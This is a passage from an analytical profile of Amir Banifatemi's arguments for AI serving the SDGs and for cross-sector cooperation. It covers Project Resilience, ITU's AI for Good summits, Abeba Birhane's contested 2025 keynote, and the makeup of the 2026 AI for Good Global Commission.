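| Pilots turned into global services | Online demonstrations |

The public platform is much simpler than McConaghy's network. Project Resilience runs it on GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, and contributors submit proposals and projects as files. This setup is cheap to run and roughly fits Banifatemi's comparison with Linux, but a midwife or mayor would probably find it hard to use without help.

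The project's volunteers planned to use Amazon's cloud services for the fuller version, according to *Building a Decision-Augmentation Platform to Address Global Issues* (Miikkulainen, Banifatemi and colleagues, 2023). This was a sensible choice for a group of just over 20 volunteers, who would have struggled to build a new kind of network. But it would have meant depending on one supplier, which participants at the project's 2023 workshop in Geneva said they wanted to avoid. They also named funding as a problem and hadn't decided whether the platform should be open source.

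Few problem owners attended that workshop either. Of the 37 people on the participant list, only two came from national public bodies, one from a Bahraini ministry and one from Brazil's telecommunications regulator. Several others worked for UN agencies. Nobody on the list represented a city or a farmers' group.

The AI Commons organisation is developing a licence that would state whether others may train AI on a piece of data, according to AI Commons' *Initiatives*. The licence could serve some of the purpose of the standard contracts Russell wanted by saving time on data permissions, but it wouldn't settle the terms of a research contract like the ones that held up his team.

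ITU now describes the Global Initiative and Project Resilience's data working group in the past tense, saying the Initiative "provided" a platform. The Initiative seems to have ended or become inactive, though ITU's page still lists Banifatemi as its chair. Cognizant has kept promoting Project Resilience. Its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, who led the group that built the first version, published a tutorial for new users in *Introducing the Project Resilience Walkthrough* (2025). Cognizant also employs Banifatemi and most of the researchers behind the two studies. McConaghy had wanted a system that didn't rely on any one party, but Project Resilience would probably struggle to continue without Cognizant.

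## His case for AI in development and for cooperation across sectors

The summit and AI Commons rested on two arguments that Banifatemi was making by 2018, that AI can speed up progress on the SDGs if everyone shares in its benefits, and that no single organisation can make this happen. He doesn't seem to have set out either argument formally, but his talks and posts contain most of the steps.

### AI and the SDGs

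Banifatemi made the first argument at the session where he introduced AI Commons. In the transcript, ITU's *Towards AI and Data Commons* (2018), it runs roughly like this:

1. AI can help with the problems behind the SDGs, including problems "that are currently not addressed".
2. Companies are likely to neglect the unprofitable ones.
3. AI will therefore speed up progress on the goals only if people build and spread it so that "everyone in the world benefits from it".

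The condition in the third step matters because the goals are meant for everyone. A crop tool that only large farms can afford might raise a country's harvest without feeding anyone who is hungry now. Vincenzo Aquaro, a UN official on the same panel, tied the condition to the UN principle of "leaving no one behind". He also said that thousands of AI applications already existed and that others could easily use them, which would mean the world needed better distribution more than new inventions.

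Banifatemi left open what counts as a benefit, saying only that people could define it "in many ways". That makes the condition hard to check. An app may be free to everyone and still be useless to a farmer with no internet connection. In July 2026, 2.2 billion people were still offline, according to ITU figures cited by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

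The argument also leaves out the possibility that AI could make some of the goals harder to reach, though it covers how AI could help with them and who might miss out.

### Why no one can do it alone

The second argument is at its shortest in Banifatemi's post for Cognizant about the 2025 summit: "no single organization, platform, or government can do this alone". Together with his 2018 talk, the post gives these steps:

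1. Problem owners, AI practitioners, data and computing usually belong to different organisations.
2. Standards for AI vary widely, and many regions lack the tools to test it.
3. So no company or government has everything it needs.
4. They therefore need shared infrastructure, "patient collaboration" and new voices, "especially those not traditionally at the table".

The first three steps are about resources, and they don't fully support the fourth. A partnership of large companies and ministries could supply most of the data, money and engineers, so the first three steps don't explain why a farmers' group or a human rights organisation should also have a say.

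At least two reasons could fill the gap. One comes from Banifatemi's own idea of the problem owner. A midwife, for example, knows things about childbirth in her district that an engineer doesn't. Rossi gave the other at the 2018 session, when she said that AI will affect everybody, so everybody should have a voice in what it becomes. Her reason is broader because it applies even to people who bring no special knowledge.

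Cooperation also takes time. In 2018 Lee, the ITU director, warned the session about an "AI for bad community" that was working hard and did "not need consensus". Opposition from some member states had held up Russell's monitoring software, for example. More partners can bring more knowledge and money, but they can also block a project.

An article that ITU published in 2019 makes a similar case, saying that the AI for Good dialogue "requires multiple actors". It is unsigned and uses "we" to mean XPRIZE, so it is better evidence of the foundation's position than of Banifatemi's, even though he led the contest it describes.

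### His emphasis in 2025

In 2018, Banifatemi mostly worried that useful AI wouldn't reach the people who needed it. By 2025, when he was Cognizant's Chief Responsible AI Officer, he was writing more about whether people could trust it.

In his post, he names two sessions he joined at that year's summit. One was an open dialogue on testing AI, with experts from the OECD, the Oxford Martin School and Berkeley. The other, on 9 July, was about learning and work in 2035. Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI futures* (2025) describes it as a workshop built around future scenarios collected from students, educators and communities. In a schedule published beforehand, Cognizant (2025) also listed him as a speaker at an 11 July workshop on standards for showing whether media are authentic, but his post doesn't mention it.

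He objected to treating testing "as a milestone rather than a continuous process". A system that passes a test before launch can still fail later because its users or surroundings change or its supplier updates it. He wanted evaluation to cover transparency and long-term reliability as well as performance, using shared frameworks that people try out in context and revise. He had made a similar point in 2018, when he said that AI needed rules running "from the design steps to the deployment steps".

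The post doesn't specify who should run the tests, what result should count as a failure or who could take a failed system out of use. These are the points on which companies, regulators and the public are most likely to disagree, and a shared framework would have to settle them.

His second concern was the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. He wrote that protecting data and coordinating agents become harder when several of them work together. His colleague Hodjat did more of the summit work on this subject. Cognizant's schedule lists him as moderating a workshop on agent security and then reporting its results on the main stage.

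On jobs, Banifatemi wrote that AI should "augment human capability, not replace it". He mentioned personalised learning, flexible credentials and lifelong education as ways to help people take part in the future economy. These would help workers adapt, but they wouldn't give an employer a reason to keep a worker whom software could replace more cheaply. Wallach had said more directly in 2018 that rapid job losses would need a political and economic response, and he mentioned a universal basic income.

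Cognizant has a commercial interest here because it makes money when businesses adopt AI, and businesses are more willing to adopt systems they trust. *Morning Keynote to be Webcast Live* (2026) describes the company as "an AI builder and technology services provider". OpenAI lists it as a partner that helps clients move "from experimentation to enterprise-scale adoption". Banifatemi's advice on testing may still be right, and a supplier whose systems keep failing will lose clients anyway. But Cognizant's interest is a good reason for someone other than suppliers to have a large part in setting the tests.

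The company was also prominent at the 2025 summit, with twelve entries on its schedule over five days. Electronic Specifier's *ITU’s AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025) lists Ravi Kumar, the company's chief executive, among the confirmed speakers.

It is unclear what Banifatemi did at the July 2026 summit, or whether he spoke there. ITU lists him on the Brain Trust, so he may have helped choose sessions. His themes were on the agenda. *Inside the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (Bustos Iliescu, 2026), a preview of the programme, mentioned the security of agents and testing frameworks. During the summit, ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents.

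The summit also included the launch of an international effort to develop a shared testing system for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. The effort builds on an ITU standard from March 2025. It is close to what Banifatemi had asked for, though no public evidence connects him to it. According to Stokel-Walker, a Chinese state-backed institute leads the work, and whoever writes the benchmarks decides what counts as safe. Participants could therefore use the same test without sharing control over it.

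### Whether good projects can hide harm

In 2018, Wallach warned about AI for Good as a whole. He did not object to the individual projects, but he worried that they might "mask some other ways in which AI can become harmful" while serving narrow interests.

Checking projects one at a time can't deal with this problem. A company might help a health ministry map malaria while also selling surveillance software to a police force that abuses it. The malaria project could pass every test while improving the company's reputation. Continuous testing wouldn't help either, because it would only confirm that the malaria map works.

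Wallach proposed a new body to watch the whole field, look for harms that nobody was dealing with and choose a suitable response. He preferred to start with "soft law", such as industry standards and insurance policies, because people can introduce it quickly and drop it when it stops being useful. He admitted that nobody can enforce it without help from governments. He hoped to hold an international congress within a year or so to set the body up.

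Banifatemi replied in a sentence or two, agreeing that governance was important and asking for rules covering design through deployment, then turned to the next speaker. His reply was about making each system safer and didn't deal with good projects drawing attention away from bad ones.

Seven years later, Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, made a harsher version of the objection on the summit's main stage. Her keynote on 8 July 2025 was called "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the habit of treating social problems as if technology could solve them.

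Birhane's best example was a welfare algorithm in Amsterdam, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025). The city wanted to score people's eligibility for benefits fairly. It left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, used only 15 criteria and asked outsiders to criticise the design. "They did everything right", she said, but the city still had to halt the system. She concluded that software couldn't fix problems that were social to begin with.

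She argued that the problem begins in the data. In one study, researchers gave AI models pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in standard English and one in another dialect. The models associated the standard version with intelligence and the other with laziness. Another study found that filters meant to clean up training data disproportionately removed terms used by racial minorities and LGBTQ people. She compared using such systems on complex historical and political issues to "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace".

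Amsterdam is a difficult case for Banifatemi because the city had followed much of the advice he gives. But it also stopped the system, which good testing is supposed to make possible. Birhane's examples are strongest as evidence against tools that judge people or their language, and much weaker against a tool like Zzapp's malaria software, which does not score people. Banifatemi's first argument is stronger for that kind of tool than for decisions about who gets welfare.

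Birhane also applied Wallach's masking objection to Microsoft and Google, which she said promoted their good works while supplying governments that were enabling war crimes. She wanted the UN to end its partnerships with such companies, and governments to regulate large cloud services as "dual use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

### The dispute over the keynote

Birhane sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before she gave her talk and her slides a week before, according to Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*. Two hours before she was due on stage, they told her to alter the talk substantially or turn it into a fireside chat without slides. She took out references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes".

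Birhane told Goudarzi (2025), in an interview in *AI for good, with caveats*, that she had also dropped a slide accusing Meta of obtaining data illegally. She refused to remove one that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that these five wouldn't stand out. They then told her she couldn't speak, but changed their minds about ten minutes later.

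ITU told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints", but it didn't deny demanding cuts. Birhane said at the time that nobody from ITU had contacted her or apologised. She later gave the full talk at MozFest, according to the podcast Computer Says Maybe.

Banifatemi doesn't appear to have commented. His post came out 17 days after the keynote and doesn't mention it. He praised the summit's "spirit of shared purpose" and its growth to "over 12,000 people". ITU's figure for that year was over 11,000, including people at the WSIS events. Birhane had complained in the keynote about measuring success by attendance. Banifatemi had no known part in the decision about her slides, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought of it. Still, Birhane, a critic who had spoken on the main stage, was an obvious example of the new voices he was asking for.

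### Company money and speakers

Companies help pay for the summit. Wikipedia's article *ITU AI for Good* lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco and Deloitte among the sponsors, but does not list Cognizant.

Three of the five companies on Birhane's disputed slide are listed as sponsors. She believes ITU was protecting their interests, though she doesn't report that any sponsor asked for changes. The organisers had another reason to be nervous, since several of the cuts concerned a war involving a UN member state. Both concerns may have influenced the cuts.

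Of the 82 main-stage speakers Birhane counted in 2025, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society. Industry also supplied a large share of the participants at the first summit. Sponsorship probably helps keep ordinary admission free, as it was in 2025. For 2026, ITU also sold Gold and Leaders passes, promising "more direct, high-level interactions".

### The Global Commission

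ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission is a harder test of the argument for cooperation. It first met on 8 July 2026, co-chaired by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes it as an attempt to connect the executives building advanced AI with political leaders. At the launch, ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who is the commission's vice-chair, said, "No organization can single-handedly put AI at the service of all humanity". Banifatemi had written nearly the same thing a year before.

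The launch announcement, reprinted in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good*, lists 44 founding members:

| Where the members come from | Number |
|---|---|
| Companies and investment firms | 27 |
| National governments | 8 |
| UN agencies and other intergovernmental bodies | 6 |
| Nonprofit groups | 2 |
| Industry associations | 1 |
| Universities | 0 |

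The two nonprofits are The B Team, a group of business leaders, and the Human Technology Foundation, whose president is a Catholic priest. Neither is the kind of group that usually speaks for people harmed by AI. The press was therefore nearly right to report that the Commission left out civil society and academics. No one from Cognizant, including Banifatemi, is on the list.

The Commission does well as a way to pool resources. Its members include senior people from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the kind of cloud providers that AI Commons lacked, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Half of its eight national government members are African, so it also includes some of the governments that Banifatemi would call problem owners. It does much worse by Rossi's standard that everyone affected should have a voice.

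More than 45 organisations and individuals objected in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They asked for independent civil society and academic members, a regular way for outside experts to contribute, and an explanation of how the Commission fitted in with the UN's other work on AI. They praised the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting held the same week, for its efforts to include them.

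Sonia Livingstone, a child safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working on the ground are the "quickest to hear the voices" of people affected by AI. Banifatemi had made essentially the same argument about problem owners, though mostly as a way to find useful projects rather than harm.

The omission would be more serious if the AI for Good Global Commission could make rules. It can only study questions, issue calls to action and encourage its members to make commitments. Still, it helps decide which questions get attention. Its *Strategic Overview* lists how the concentration of computing and data affects AI's development as one of its subjects. Several members run companies that hold a great deal of both, so the Commission would benefit from members who have no stake in the answer.

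ITU doesn't seem to have answered the letter publicly, but it has changed its description of the Commission. It previously wrote on its page that the Commission brought together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". It has since removed "civil society" and added that new commissioners "are set to join", bringing a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives", but it kept the word "multistakeholder".
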